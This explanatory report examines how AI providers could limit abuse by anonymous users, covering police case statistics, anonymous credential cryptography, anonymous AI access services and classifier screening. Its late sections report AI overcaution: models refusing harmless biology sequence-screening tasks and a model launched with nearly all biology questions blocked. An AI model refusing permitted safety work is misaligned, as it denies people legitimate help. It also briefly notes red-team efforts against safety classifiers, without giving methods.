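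A banned AI customer usually has no reputation to lose, and a new account works as well as the old one. An AI company could change this by giving higher usage limits to accounts with a long record of good behavior. An anonymous customer who was banned would then lose those limits, much as a vendor who takes a new name loses the reputation built under the old one.

### How many offenders the police find

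Press releases leave out the people police never found, but a few cases allow a rough comparison between how many people used a site and how many were caught. Police in Brazil investigated a forum for child sexual abuse material between 2014 and 2016. *Unravelling the dynamics of child sexual exploitation material circulation* (Divakarmurthy, da Cunha and colleagues, 2024) reports that the forum had 9,280 users and that police made almost 70 arrests.

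| Case | Users | People found | For every 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playpen | More than 150,000 members | At least 870 arrested | About 6 |
| Brazilian forum | 9,280 | Almost 70 arrested | About 8 |
| Operation Alice | About 10,000 who paid | 440 identified | 44 |
| Operation TorNado | More than 600,000 on one of the five markets | 354 arrested | Less than 1 |

The true rates could be quite different. One person can have several accounts, and many members of a site may never have logged in while the police were watching. Police may also identify people without arresting them, or arrest them in a different operation. Even so, the errors would have to be very large for most users to have been caught. The rate is highest for Operation Alice, the only case in which everyone counted had made a payment, but one case isn't enough to show that payments explain the higher rate.

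Investigations also take a lot of police work. Shutting down Archetyp, the market with more than 600,000 users, required about 300 officers for three days of raids, according to HSToday's *Europe-Wide Takedown Hits Longest-Standing Dark Web Drug Market, Europol Says*. Eurojust's *Largest illegal trading platform for drugs taken down* (2025) reports that the raids and the investigation behind them led to eight arrests. Police can make such an effort for a huge drug market or a child abuse ring, but not for every person who sends threats or guesses passwords through Tor.

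Most of the harm has usually happened by the time anyone is arrested. Archetyp had been open for more than five years and had sold at least €250 million worth of drugs. The two people in Ohio were dead before investigators began tracing the vendor. Closing a forum may not end the harm to the children in its pictures. Bongen's *The internet forgets nothing, as long as it's not supposed to forget* criticizes German federal police for failing to systematically remove abuse material shared on such forums because leading investigators considered finding the offenders more important.

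### What made identification possible

The offenders in these cases had to keep returning to the same sites. Playpen and Hansa had lasting addresses, so the police could take them over and wait for visitors. The offenders' regular habits also helped the police. Divakarmurthy and colleagues found that many users of the Brazilian forum returned at the same time each day, and the Boystown administrator was online often enough for Telefónica to find him within days. An AI company can look for similar patterns if customers have lasting accounts, even pseudonymous ones, but not if their access is unlinkable.

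Payments also helped investigators find offenders, both in Operation Alice and in a Norwegian-led operation in 2026. OCCRP's *Seven-Country Operation Nets 28 Child Abuse Suspects* (2026) reports that investigators traced cryptocurrency as part of the Norwegian-led operation, which led to 28 arrests. Paying for an AI model with a bank card or traceable cryptocurrency leaves the same kind of trail, which free access or truly anonymous payment would remove.

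The police could also start from the harm and work backward to the offender. Drugs have to reach a buyer, and an overdose or an abused child may give investigators a lead. Some misuse of AI would leave similar evidence. If a swindler uses a model to write thousands of fraudulent emails, the victims can report them, and the money has to go to an account. Investigators could follow that money even if the AI company never knew the swindler's name.

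Police would have far fewer leads if someone asked a model a few questions about making a weapon, paid nothing and never came back. There would be no site to seize, no habit to observe and perhaps no victim until an attack. An identity check could help most in a case like this, but only if the company kept the conversation and somebody recognized the danger in it. Otherwise the name would be one of millions in the company's records.

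## Cryptographic designs for excluding abusers without identifying them

Many websites respond to abuse by blocking all Tor users. Henry and Goldberg's *Formalizing Anonymous Blacklisting Systems* attributes this to websites being unable to tell anonymous users apart.

Cryptographers have spent decades looking for ways to ban one anonymous visitor without banning the others. Most of their designs use anonymous credentials, digital tokens that prove a right, such as permission to send 100 requests, without revealing who holds it. Some let a site cancel a person's credential without learning her name or what else she has done. But cryptography alone can't stop her from getting another credential, so every design also depends on something that is hard to get twice, such as money, a phone number or an identity document.

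### Nymble

Researchers built Nymble so that sites such as Wikipedia could ban individual vandals who used Tor. The project's page, *Nymble*, describes it as a way to block people by their internet address while keeping that address hidden from the site. According to *Nymble Overview*, it relies on two separately run servers, the Pseudonym Manager and the Nymble Manager. A user who wants to edit an encyclopedia through Tor would go through these steps:

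1. She connects to the Pseudonym Manager without using Tor. The server sees her internet address and gives her a pseudonym, a code that stays the same for a fixed time, such as a day.
2. She connects to the Nymble Manager through Tor, shows her pseudonym and names the encyclopedia. The server gives her a set of tickets that work only on that site, one for each short period of the day.
3. She visits the encyclopedia through Tor and presents the ticket for the current period.
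4. If she vandalizes an article, the encyclopedia sends her ticket to the Nymble Manager with a complaint.
5. The Nymble Manager sends back a number called a seed. The encyclopedia uses it to calculate her remaining tickets for the day and refuses them.

| Who | Her internet address | The site she visits | What she does there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonym Manager | Yes | No | No |
| Nymble Manager | No | Yes | No |
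| Encyclopedia | No | Yes | Yes, but it can't link her visits before a complaint |

The ban works only forward in time because of the way Nymble produces the tickets. Each period's seed comes from the previous one through a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. Another one-way function turns each seed into a ticket:

```
seed 1  -->  seed 2  -->  seed 3  -->  seed 4
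   |            |            |            |
ticket 1     ticket 2     ticket 3     ticket 4
```

If the encyclopedia complains during the third period, it receives seed 3 and can calculate seed 4, ticket 4 and everything after them. It can't work backward to seed 2, so it can't tell which of that morning's earlier edits were hers. The next day she gets a new pseudonym and the ban ends.

Speed was not the main obstacle to adoption. According to a set of slides, also titled *Nymble*, a list of 500 banned tickets is 17 kilobytes and takes less than 3 milliseconds to update.

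A bigger problem was that users had to trust the two managers not to pool their records. Together, the managers could connect a user's address to the sites she visited and, with a site's help, learn what she did there. Later designs removed this danger, but they needed much more computation or a complicated way of handing out credentials. Somebody also had to run the managers, and websites had to install unfamiliar software for a small share of their visitors, which probably didn't seem worth the effort when they could easily block Tor instead.

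Years later, it still wasn't clear who would develop the idea. In February 2014 a developer proposed building this kind of ban into Tor and asked for earlier research. In *Request for references for anonymous blocklisting (blacklisting)*, Dingledine (2014) pointed him to Nymble and to a variant that Dingledine had heard was the most plausible. The Tor Project's *A call to arms* appealed for people and funding to help websites accept anonymous users, and predicted that this work could easily grow as large as Tor itself.

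### Signing a message without seeing it

Many newer designs use blind signatures, which let a company sign a message without being able to read it. This is like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the letter inside.

To illustrate the method with small numbers, suppose a company publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. Every calculation uses only the remainder after dividing by 33. The company signs a message by raising it to the 7th power. Anyone can check a signature by raising it to the 3rd power and seeing whether the result is the message.

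A user wants a signature on the message 4 but doesn't want the company to see it. She secretly picks 2 as a blinding factor:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The user hides her message | 4 × 2³ | 32 |
| The company signs what it received | 32⁷ | 32 |
| The user removes the blinding factor | 32 ÷ 2 | 16 |
| Anyone checks the signature | 16³ = 4,096 | 4 |

The company receives 32 and sends back 32, a coincidence of using such small numbers. Raising a number to the 7th power undoes raising it to the 3rd, so signing turns the 2³ in the hidden message back into 2. The company's reply is therefore the true signature multiplied by 2. Dividing by 2 removes the blinding factor and leaves 16, the same signature the company would have produced by signing the message 4 directly.

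When the user later shows the message 4 and the signature 16, the company can confirm that it signed the message. But it can't tell that the message came from the visitor who sent 32, because a visitor could also have sent 32 to get a signature on the message 2, using 25 as the blinding factor.

With a number as small as 33, anyone could work out the secret 7. Real systems use numbers more than 600 digits long, and nobody is known to be able to work out the secret from one that size with an ordinary computer.

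### Privacy Pass

Privacy Pass turns blind signatures into tokens that a user can spend once. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains how the system can enforce a rate limit, a cap on how many requests each user may send in a given period. A user might log in to an account and receive 100 tokens an hour. Each token is a long random number that her software chose, with a blind signature on that number. She spends one token with each request, and the website checks that the signature is valid and that nobody has used the number before.

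The token shows that she is entitled to send the request, but neither the website nor the company that signed the token can tell from it which account the request came from or which other requests are hers.

Privacy Pass came out of the dispute over Tor users and CAPTCHAs. Privacy Pass's developers wanted Tor users to face fewer Cloudflare CAPTCHAs, according to Mozilla. Cloudflare announced support for the system in 2017. A user who solved one CAPTCHA received several tokens and could use each one on a later visit instead of solving another CAPTCHA.

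Privacy Pass is now widely used, but mostly for other purposes. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) reports that the company handles billions of tokens a day, mainly for privacy relays, which hide their customers' internet addresses. Apple uses the tokens in its relay and in its private AI service, and the search engine Kagi uses them to let paying customers search without having their searches linked to their accounts.

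The cryptography protects only the token. If a user collects a token at 10:00:00 and spends one at 10:00:01 while few other people are active, a company that sees both events can guess that they are connected. *STAR* (Akama, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a weakness of Privacy Pass when the organizations involved share their records.

A more serious drawback for handling abuse is that nobody can cancel one user's tokens. If a website catches a user misbehaving on her third request, it can refuse that request, but she still has 97 tokens that the website can't tell apart from everyone else's.

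### Two kinds of reusable credential

Engineers at Cloudflare, Google and elsewhere are developing two replacements for large batches of tokens. In one, the anonymous rate-limited credential (ARC), the user gets a single credential and her software derives up to a fixed number of tokens from it. She can use several tokens at once and safely use the same credential on different websites.

In Cloudflare's measurements, its server needed 1.35 milliseconds to issue an ARC credential good for 1,000 requests, compared with 99 milliseconds to issue 1,000 tokens by one of the older methods. Checking each request took longer, about 0.74 milliseconds instead of 0.06. A website still can't cancel an ARC credential after issuing it.

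The other design, anonymous credit tokens (ACT), does allow cancellation. It works like a prepaid card that the shop replaces after every purchase. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026) lists private access to AI models among the uses of ACT.

Suppose a customer buys 100 credits from an AI company. She may pay by bank card, so the company knows that she bought them, but it can't connect the purchase to what she asks later. She then sends a question:

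1. Her software reserves 10 credits. It shows the company a one-time number from her credential and proves that the balance is at least 10, without revealing what the balance is.
2. The company checks that it hasn't seen the number before and records it. The old credential is now worthless, including the 90 credits she didn't reserve.
3. The model writes an answer that costs 6 credits.
4. The company refunds the 4 credits she didn't use and signs a new credential without seeing its balance. Her software completes the credential, which now holds 94 credits and has a new one-time number.

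The company sees that somebody reserved 10 credits and used 6. It doesn't see her balance go from 100 to 90 to 94, so it can't use the balance to link her questions.

For the first step, the customer has to prove that her balance after the reservation, 90 credits, isn't negative. Her software breaks 90 into powers of two, 64 + 16 + 8 + 2, and hides each part. It then proves that the hidden parts are powers of two and add up to the correct balance. A negative balance couldn't pass, because adding powers of two never gives a negative number. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof, since it proves a statement without revealing anything else.

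The protocol that Schlesinger and Meunier specify is simpler than this example. It sets the price before the request, so a customer who spends 10 of 100 credits gets a new credential with 90. Cloudflare's proposal would instead deduct credits according to the resources a request used. This would suit an AI company better, because nobody knows in advance exactly how long an answer will be.

If the customer's question is clearly abusive, the company can skip the fourth step, so she doesn't get a new credential. Her old one no longer works, so she loses her access and everything she had left. The company has fined her without knowing who she is or how large the fine was.

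But the company has to make this decision from a single request. Cloudflare calls this a fundamental limitation of a simpler scheme it considered, because an attack may only become apparent over many requests. Credit tokens partly solve this by letting the company charge more for suspicious requests. If an ordinary question takes 6 credits and a suspicious one takes 30, a customer who starts with 100 credits has only 10 left after three suspicious questions, even though the company never learns that the same person asked all three. But if she divides a harmful project into questions that each look innocent, she is charged only the ordinary 6 credits for each.

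Credit tokens also allow only one request at a time, because the customer has to wait for her new credential before sending the next request. This makes a credential harder to share, since the first person to spend it makes any other copy useless. A customer can still hold several credentials and use them at once, so the company has to control how many it issues.

An honest customer could lose her credits if the connection failed before the refund arrived. Schlesinger and Meunier's design lets a company keep a record of the transaction and send the refund later, but the company may delete the record after a time. A customer whom the company wrongly punished would have a harder problem, because to appeal she would probably have to show the company which request was hers.

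Credit tokens take more computation to use than ARC. Cloudflare's server needed about 1.8 milliseconds to check a request and prepare the new credential. That matters to a website facing a flood of traffic, but it is tiny compared with the computation needed to run a large AI model. The present version also requires the same organization to issue and accept the credentials. This is awkward for the open web, but an AI company selling credits for its own models would do both anyway.

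### Cloudflare's plan for AI agents

Cloudflare's 2025 proposal was a response to AI agents, programs that visit websites and carry out tasks for their users. Thousands of agents may reach a website from the same few internet addresses because they run in one AI company's data center. If one user's agent attacks a site, blocking those addresses would shut out everyone else's agents too. Tor users already have this problem with exit relays.

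Under the proposal, the AI company would give each user a limited supply of anonymous credentials for their agent. The agent would present an ARC credential on its first visit to a website and receive credit tokens to use there. The site could then take away credits from an agent that misbehaved, or cancel its credential, without affecting the company's other users.

Cloudflare published a small demonstration in which an agent received three credits and spent them to look at a pizza menu. This shows that the software runs, but the demonstration did not test it against attackers. Schlesinger reported in *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration* that Cloudflare and Google were exploring the use of credit tokens to limit AI agents, and that the Chrome and Firefox teams were exploring similar technology for the web.

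### PACT

In June 2026, *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google and Microsoft were developing a broader system called Private Access Control Tokens (PACT). It would let one website vouch for a visitor to another without either site learning where else she goes.

Mozilla gives the example of a company that sells a VPN, a service that hides customers' internet addresses. Websites often block VPN users for the same reason they block Tor users. Under PACT, the VPN company would give each subscriber a few endorsements, which are tokens showing that someone vouches for her. When a subscriber visited an online shop, her browser would exchange an endorsement for a credential from the shop. The shop would know that one of the organizations it trusts had vouched for her, but not which one.

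The credential works much like a credit token. The shop can raise a visitor's allowance if she behaves well, lower it if she doesn't, and ban her by refusing to return an updated credential. A visitor without an endorsement would still have the usual options, such as solving a CAPTCHA or opening an account.

*Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) describes the protocol behind PACT and gives a formula for how much abuse it allows. An abuser who has E endorsements and can send X requests before losing each credential can send X × E requests in total, so 10 endorsements at 50 requests each allow 500. The shop can lower X by detecting abuse sooner, but it depends on the endorsing organizations to keep E small.

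Hiding who vouched for a visitor makes this harder. Suppose a shop accepts endorsements from a bank, which knows its customers well, and from a free email service, where anyone can open ten accounts. The shop can't tell the two endorsements apart, so it has to give everyone the same starting allowance. Mozilla acknowledges that in practice this allowance would have to be set for the weakest organization the shop accepts.

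The shop would also have trouble finding out which organization was vouching for abusers. Mozilla suggests combining encrypted reports from many visits, so that the shop could see each organization's rate of abuse but not each visitor's. In the July 2026 draft, the section on this feature was still only a note about what it should cover. *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026) reports that PACT was not yet in operation on 31 July.

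In its 2026 article, Cloudflare says that a system for accessing the web can be decentralized, anonymous or accountable, but only two of these at once. The open web needs to be decentralized, because no single company should decide who may visit every website. An AI company already controls access to its own models, so it can give up decentralization more easily. Its problem is therefore simpler than the one PACT is meant to solve.

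### What anonymity rules out

In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) apply the same ideas to bots that collect information from websites, and they are unusually frank about the drawbacks. A site could limit how many requests a bot made, or admit only bots that met certain conditions. But it couldn't keep a list of particular bots to allow or ban, or audit what one bot had done over time. They conclude that anonymous authentication rules out any control that depends on knowing who the abuser is.

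They also note that some kinds of misuse, such as trying stolen passwords, become harder to detect when a site can't link the attempts. And if registering takes little money or effort, one bot can obtain several credentials. These drawbacks would apply to an AI company too. It could cancel the credential behind a dangerous request, but it couldn't check the same user's earlier requests for anything worse.

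### STAR

Akama and colleagues designed STAR to enforce rate limits on anonymous users more quickly. Earlier systems that kept users anonymous even when organizations shared their records relied on slow mathematical proofs. STAR instead uses a protected area of the server's processor, designed to keep the server's operator from reading its contents.

The user registers once and receives a credential. With each request, her software sends an encrypted message containing the credential, the current time period and a request number. The protected area decrypts the message and turns its contents into a code, which it passes to the rest of the server. If the limit is 100 requests an hour, a user who makes a 101st request within the hour has to reuse a number. That produces a code the server has already received, so it refuses the request. The codes don't reveal which requests came from the same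 person.

STAR handled about 13,900 requests a second on each processor core and was about 28 times as fast as ARC and another earlier system. The STAR paper mentions AI services for sensitive subjects such as health as a possible use, because these services have to limit each customer's requests but shouldn't track what they ask.

The limit holds only if a person can't register many times. Akama and colleagues treat preventing this as a separate problem and assume that the service reliably verifies identity at registration. STAR therefore still depends on an identity check, but it shows how a company could check someone's identity once and still be unable to connect her name to her later requests. It isn't designed to ban anyone, so if a user stays under the limit, the company can refuse a harmful request but can't cancel the credential behind it.

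### Proofs of security and evidence of use

Akama and colleagues prove that a STAR user can't exceed the limit and that the company can't link her requests, assuming, among other things, that nobody breaks into the protected hardware. No proof of this kind can show that abuse would fall if a company adopted the system, because that depends on how well the company recognizes abuse and how easily people can get new credentials.

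| Design | What its developers have shown | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Nymble | Low running costs for a list of 500 bans | No wide use |
| Privacy Pass | A published internet standard | Billions of tokens a day |
| ARC and credit tokens | Draft specifications and measured speeds | A demonstration; companies exploring wider use |
| PACT | An outline and a draft protocol | Not in operation as of 31 July 2026 |
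| Rescorla and Barnes's design | A draft without significant security analysis | None reported |
| STAR | Security proofs and measured speeds | A working prototype |

Privacy Pass is the only design here with a long record of heavy use, but it can't cancel an individual's access. Its main users are relay services that already know their subscribers, so the billions of tokens it handles a day are good evidence that it works at scale, but not that it keeps abusers out. Mozilla writes that Apple's version has shown rate limits to be effective, but gives no figures. Cloudflare wrote in April 2026 that no widely deployed system made the same person both anonymous and accountable.

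### What an abuser has to get again

A ban on an anonymous credential is only as strong as the obstacle to getting another one. Otherwise an abuser can carry out a Sybil attack, posing as many people to escape limits and bans. Mozilla argues that almost anything will serve as an obstacle if honest users already have it and attackers can't cheaply get it in bulk. The main candidates have different weaknesses:

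| What a user needs | How an abuser gets another | Who may lose access |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Pays again | People who can't afford it or have no safe way to pay |
| A phone number | Buys or rents another number | People without a phone, and those whose number is registered in their name |
| An approved device | Buys another device | People with older devices or independent software |
| An identity document | Borrows, steals or forges one | People without documents or with reason to hide their identity |

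Charging for access has the advantage that an abuser must pay as much for a second subscription as for the first. But an ordinary price is a weak penalty, because the abuser also gets the service. Someone who pays $20 for a month and loses access on the last day has lost almost nothing. Prepaid credits are a better deterrent if the company confiscates a large unused balance. Even then, a wealthy organization may treat the losses as a business expense.

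Phone numbers and email addresses are convenient because most people already have them. They are also much easier for an attacker to collect than passports, though neither Mozilla nor the draft protocol gives an estimate of their bulk price.

Tying credentials to devices can be a stronger obstacle. Apple's system uses special hardware to confirm that a person is using a genuine device with approved software. An abuser who needs 100 credentials may have to buy 100 devices, although they could sell them afterwards. Mozilla objects that such checks give manufacturers control over who may use the web. Cloudflare proposes judging any such system by whether people anywhere can still build their own device or browser and get online.

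Identity documents are the hardest of the four to obtain honestly more than once. But combining them with anonymous credentials creates a problem that ordinary accounts don't have. Suppose an organization checks a user's passport and gives her one anonymous credential a year. If an AI company cancels the credential in March for abuse, the organization doesn't know whose it was, so it gives her a new one in January along with everybody else.

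The ban therefore lasts until the next renewal, much as a Nymble ban ended with the day. Less frequent renewals would make bans longer, but honest users who lost a credential would also wait longer for a replacement. Some other designs allow a lasting ban by requiring every user to prove that none of the credentials on a ban list is hers, without revealing which one she holds. This proof takes more computing as the list grows, whereas a company that identifies its users only has to keep a record of the banned names.

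### When a ban deters

A ban deters an abuser who wants to profit only if a new credential costs more than the abuser can gain by misusing it. Whether it does depends on *c*, the cost of getting a new credential, including any balance the abuser loses; *b*, the value to the abuser of one abusive request; and *p*, the chance that the company catches each abusive request and cancels the credential.

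If the company catches one abusive request in 100, an abuser can expect to send about 100 before losing the credential. In general the number is 1/*p*, so the abuse is worth about *b*/*p* for each credential. The ban deters when

*c* > *b*/*p*

A price that deters one kind of abuse can be far too low to deter another, as two examples with invented figures show. Suppose a spammer earns 2 cents from each message a model writes, and the model's provider catches one message in 100. Each credential earns the spammer about $2 before the provider blocks it, so a price of $5 makes the spam unprofitable. Now suppose a rival company collects the model's answers to train its own model, which is known as distillation. Each answer is worth 10 cents to the rival, and the provider detects only one request in 1,000. A credential is then worth about $100, so the rival will pay $5 for as many as it can get.

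The company could raise the cost to more than $100, but mistakes would then be expensive for honest customers. If the company wrongly cancels a credential after one in 10,000 honest requests, a customer who sends 1,000 requests a month has about a one in ten chance of losing hers each month. This costs her an average of 50 cents a month if a credential costs $5, and $10 a month if it costs $100.

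Another option is to limit what a new credential can do. If it allows only 50 requests, the rival gets at most $5 worth of answers from it, so collecting them is unprofitable if a credential costs more than that. Mozilla's design raises the limit as a user builds up a record of good behavior, so honest users wouldn't be stuck at 50. But a rival's questions may look ordinary, in which case its limit would rise too.

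The calculation doesn't hold for someone who needs only one dangerous answer, because a later ban takes away nothing they still want. The company has to recognize and refuse the request the first time.

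## Anonymous access to AI models in practice: what providers can still see and do

People can already use fairly capable AI models without giving a name, either directly or through an intermediary. In nearly every case, the company that runs the model still sees each question and can refuse to answer it. Tor's relay operators never had that kind of control. But the questions themselves can reveal who is asking.

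### Chatbots that need no account

OpenAI lets visitors to the ChatGPT home page chat without signing up. They can have only one conversation at a time and can't save it, according to OpenAI's *The ChatGPT home page*. OpenAI trains its models on these chats unless the visitor turns that setting off. As of July 2026, the option wasn't available in Europe outside the UK.

Using ChatGPT without an account is less anonymous than it appears, because the visitor's browser connects directly to OpenAI, which receives her internet address along with her question. Tor could hide the address, but the paper on ProxyGPT, another anonymous service, reports that account-free ChatGPT didn't work over Tor when tested.

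Visitors without an account probably also get a weak model. In August 2026, even people with free accounts could use only the smallest model in OpenAI's latest family, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026). When OpenAI introduced account-free access in April 2024, it also blocked more kinds of requests for those users than for people who logged in. Willison noted in *OpenAI: Start using ChatGPT instantly* that the company didn't explain what these extra restrictions were. It isn't clear whether they still apply, but they show that a company can offer anonymous users less instead of asking who they are.

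### Duck.ai

DuckDuckGo's chatbot service, Duck.ai, is a proxy: it passes users' questions to AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so that they appear to come from DuckDuckGo. According to DuckDuckGo's *How does Duck.ai protect my privacy?*, the service removes the user's IP address and other identifying data before passing on each question.

Duck.ai's free users can choose among smaller models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Subscribers to its most expensive plan can also use Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol. Duck.ai doesn't offer Claude Fable 5.2, which belongs to a class that Anthropic considers more capable and more dangerous in cybersecurity and biology. Two leading AI companies are therefore willing to offer some of their models, but not all, to people they can't identify.

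Subscribers don't need an account either. DuckDuckGo gives each subscription a random ID and says it doesn't connect this ID to credit card information. Apple, Google or the payment company Stripe handles the payment and knows who paid.

The AI companies have agreed to delete Duck.ai prompts and answers as soon as they have replied, with some exceptions. Anthropic may keep chats when the law requires it or when it needs them to combat malicious use. It could then study an abusive conversation, but the only IP address attached would be DuckDuckGo's.

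DuckDuckGo's *Duck.ai Privacy Policy and Terms of Service* allows it to suspend people who break its rules. It would have trouble enforcing this against free users, because it stores nothing that would let it recognize them the next day. It limits their daily use but doesn't reveal how. According to DuckDuckGo's *Does Duck.ai have usage limits?*, people on a VPN or a mobile network may hit the limit as soon as they start. Such networks often put many people behind one IP address, as a Tor exit does, so Tor users could well have the same problem.

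A company called Tinfoil runs two of the free models in a protected area of its servers, where it can't read the questions or the answers. Tinfoil can therefore see little more than a Tor relay can, and it can't monitor conversations for abuse. The models can still refuse requests because they were trained to. Both are open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, so hiding the conversations from Tinfoil gives an abuser little that wasn't already available.

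### Services that use Tor or volunteers

LLM-Tor is an open-source project that sells access to commercial AI models. A customer buys credits under her own identity and exchanges them for blind-signed tokens, which don't reveal who bought them. She then sends each question through Tor with a token attached. A moderation program checks the question before the service passes it to an AI company.

Each request also carries two longer-lasting tokens, one issued once per account and the other monthly. These let LLM-Tor link requests from the same customer, and ban her, without learning which customer she is. Its users therefore have pseudonymous rather than unlinkable access.

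Gupta, who developed LLM-Tor, calls it a middle ground. Running a model on one's own computer protects privacy better but means giving up frontier models.

The Open Anonymity Project's *oa-chat* gives the user a new anonymous key for every session. Its developers say that neither they nor the AI company can link one session to the next. A ban on a key would then last only as long as the session.

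With ProxyGPT, a user picks a volunteer from a list and sends them a question through Tor or a similar network. The volunteer submits the question to a chatbot and returns the answer. Since a dishonest volunteer could invent an answer, the system regularly audits volunteers, using cryptographic evidence of what the chatbot's website sent.

ProxyGPT's volunteers are in much the same position as Tor exit operators. If a stranger asks how to make a bomb, the request comes from the volunteer's internet address and perhaps from the volunteer's account. An AI company that asked for ID might also have the volunteer's passport on file. ProxyGPT began as an academic project, and there is little sign that it has attracted enough volunteers to test how well they would tolerate this risk.

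| Service | Who sees the user's address | Who sees the payment | Who reads the question | Models | Use over Tor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT without an account | OpenAI | No payment | OpenAI | Probably only the smallest | Failed when ProxyGPT's developers tried it |
| Duck.ai | DuckDuckGo | Apple, Google or Stripe, if she subscribes | DuckDuckGo's servers and usually the AI company | Up to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol | Uncertain; usage limits may get in the way |
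| LLM-Tor | LLM-Tor when she buys credits, but not when she chats | LLM-Tor and a payment company | LLM-Tor, its moderation service and the AI company | Commercial models such as ChatGPT's | Built in |
| ProxyGPT | Neither the volunteer nor the AI company | Not the AI company | The volunteer and the AI company | Those the volunteer can use | Built in, or a similar network |

An AI company can't ban an individual who reaches it through one of these services, but it could cut off the whole service. That risk gives the services a strong reason to control abuse themselves. Honest users could lose access because of what others did, just as Tor users do when a website blocks an exit relay.

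### Refusing a request without knowing who sent it

An AI company can read what each user asks for, so its model can decline to help, and separate programs called classifiers can check both the question and the answer for dangerous content.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes how the company screens requests to its most capable generally available models. Classifiers check every request, including files and search results the model reads. If they detect a risky request about hacking or biology, a less capable Claude model answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic blocks some other requests outright, such as attempts to extract the model's private reasoning.

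Anthropic also charges for some of the requests it blocks, to make organized attacks on its safeguards more expensive. Anonymous credit tokens would let providers do much the same by charging more for suspicious requests. Honest customers sometimes pay for requests that the classifiers block by mistake, though Anthropic says it charges only in the categories where mistakes are rarest.

The best published figures on such mistakes come from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes classifiers that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier that needs very little compute checks every conversation using the model's internal activity. It passes suspicious conversations to a more accurate classifier, which needs more compute and makes the final decision.

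On real traffic, the system flagged 0.05 percent of conversations, compared with 0.38 percent for an earlier version. Testers then spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat the new system, and none found a method that got it to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Someone might still find one, since experts outside the official testing program had found such methods for an intermediate version, though it took them a lot of effort.

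### False alarms

A false alarm rate of one in 2,000 is low enough for refusing requests but far too high for banning users. Suppose a company handles 10 million conversations in a day, and ten of them (an invented figure) are serious attempts to build a weapon. If the classifiers flag 0.05 percent of the conversations and catch all ten attempts, they flag 5,000 conversations, of which 4,990 are innocent. Refusing to answer in those 4,990 would be a nuisance to the users, but banning them all or giving their names to the police would be a scandal.

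Users also vary widely around this average. A person who asks for recipes may never trigger a weapons classifier, while a virologist may do so every day. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In August 2026, Anthropic introduced a more precise classifier, which in its tests reduced the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85 percent. People could then get help with lab results and schoolwork, but the model was still unusable for professional biology research because Anthropic continued to block subjects such as virology and toxicology.

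Anthropic made this choice because it judged that one serious misuse in biology could be catastrophic. The next version, Fable 5.1, raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but Anthropic reported that it was still more likely to block requests than the less capable Opus 5.

*BioFirewall* (2026) gives an example of how badly refusals can miss their target. Researchers asked AI models to screen 200 biological sequences for danger. Half of the sequences stood in for toxins and half were harmless:

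| Model | Toxin stand-ins it refused to screen | Harmless sequences it refused to screen |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71 of 100 | 18 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57 of 100 | 37 of 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

Screening sequences is a safety task, so even the refusals in the middle column were unhelpful. The test is too specialized to show how often these models refuse ordinary questions, but it shows that two models from the same company can have quite different thresholds for refusing. It also shows that a model can refuse many harmless requests while still accepting many that look dangerous.

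### When the answer depends on who is asking

Better classifiers can reduce these mistakes, but some requests are dangerous or harmless depending on who sends them. A security expert hired by a bank to try to break into its systems could send an AI model the same request as a thief. In a post on its cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic writes that the difference lies in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". For Fable 5, it expected to block such requests from everyone until it had better ways to give access only to people it trusted.

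Anonymity has a drawback that mostly affects honest experts. A company that doesn't know who its users are has to treat a bank's expert the same way it treats a thief. It can then offer everyone a more limited model, or offer the full model only to people who have shown that they need it.

However, a passport wouldn't solve the expert's problem, because it would show her name and nationality but not that the bank had hired her. A letter from the bank would be better evidence. In principle, her professional association could also give her an anonymous credential proving that she was a qualified security tester, so the AI company wouldn't need to learn her name.

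### Which controls need a name

Refusals and filters work without any information about the user. Most other controls work better if the provider can recognize returning users, but only a few depend heavily on knowing who they legally are.

| Control | Knowing nothing about the user | Knowing a lasting pseudonym | Knowing a legal identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the model | Works | Works | Works; may help a verified expert get more |
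| Content filter | Works within a session | Can also compare sessions | Adds little |
| Rate limit | Rough, by address or paid token | Reliable for each account | Reliable for each person |
| Warning | Possible, but the company can't remember it | Can lead to a ban | Adds little |
| Ban | At most, cancels a paid token | Lasts until the user opens a new account | Much harder to escape |
| Linking related accounts | Only by guessing from the text | By payment, device or writing | Much more certain |
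| Age limit | Only by asking | By estimating from past use | By checking a document |
| Report to police | The content alone | The content and the account's history | A name as well |

Duck.ai applies several of these controls with almost no information about its users. Its terms require users to be at least 18 or have a parent's supervision. According to DuckDuckGo's *What AI chat models are available?*, Duck.ai doesn't filter answers itself and relies on the AI companies' moderation.

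DuckDuckGo takes a stricter approach to child sexual abuse material. An outside company scans every image and file that users upload, without receiving their IP addresses, and DuckDuckGo reports any abuse material to the authorities. What the police can learn from an image may be enough to start looking for the child, but often not for the person who uploaded it.

DuckDuckGo also measures how people use the service without tracking individuals. It takes random messages, has an AI model sort them into about 40 broad topics, and then discards the messages. A company could use a similar method to notice a sudden rise in requests for malware and tighten its filters, although it wouldn't know whether one person or a thousand had sent the requests.

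### How prompts reveal their authors

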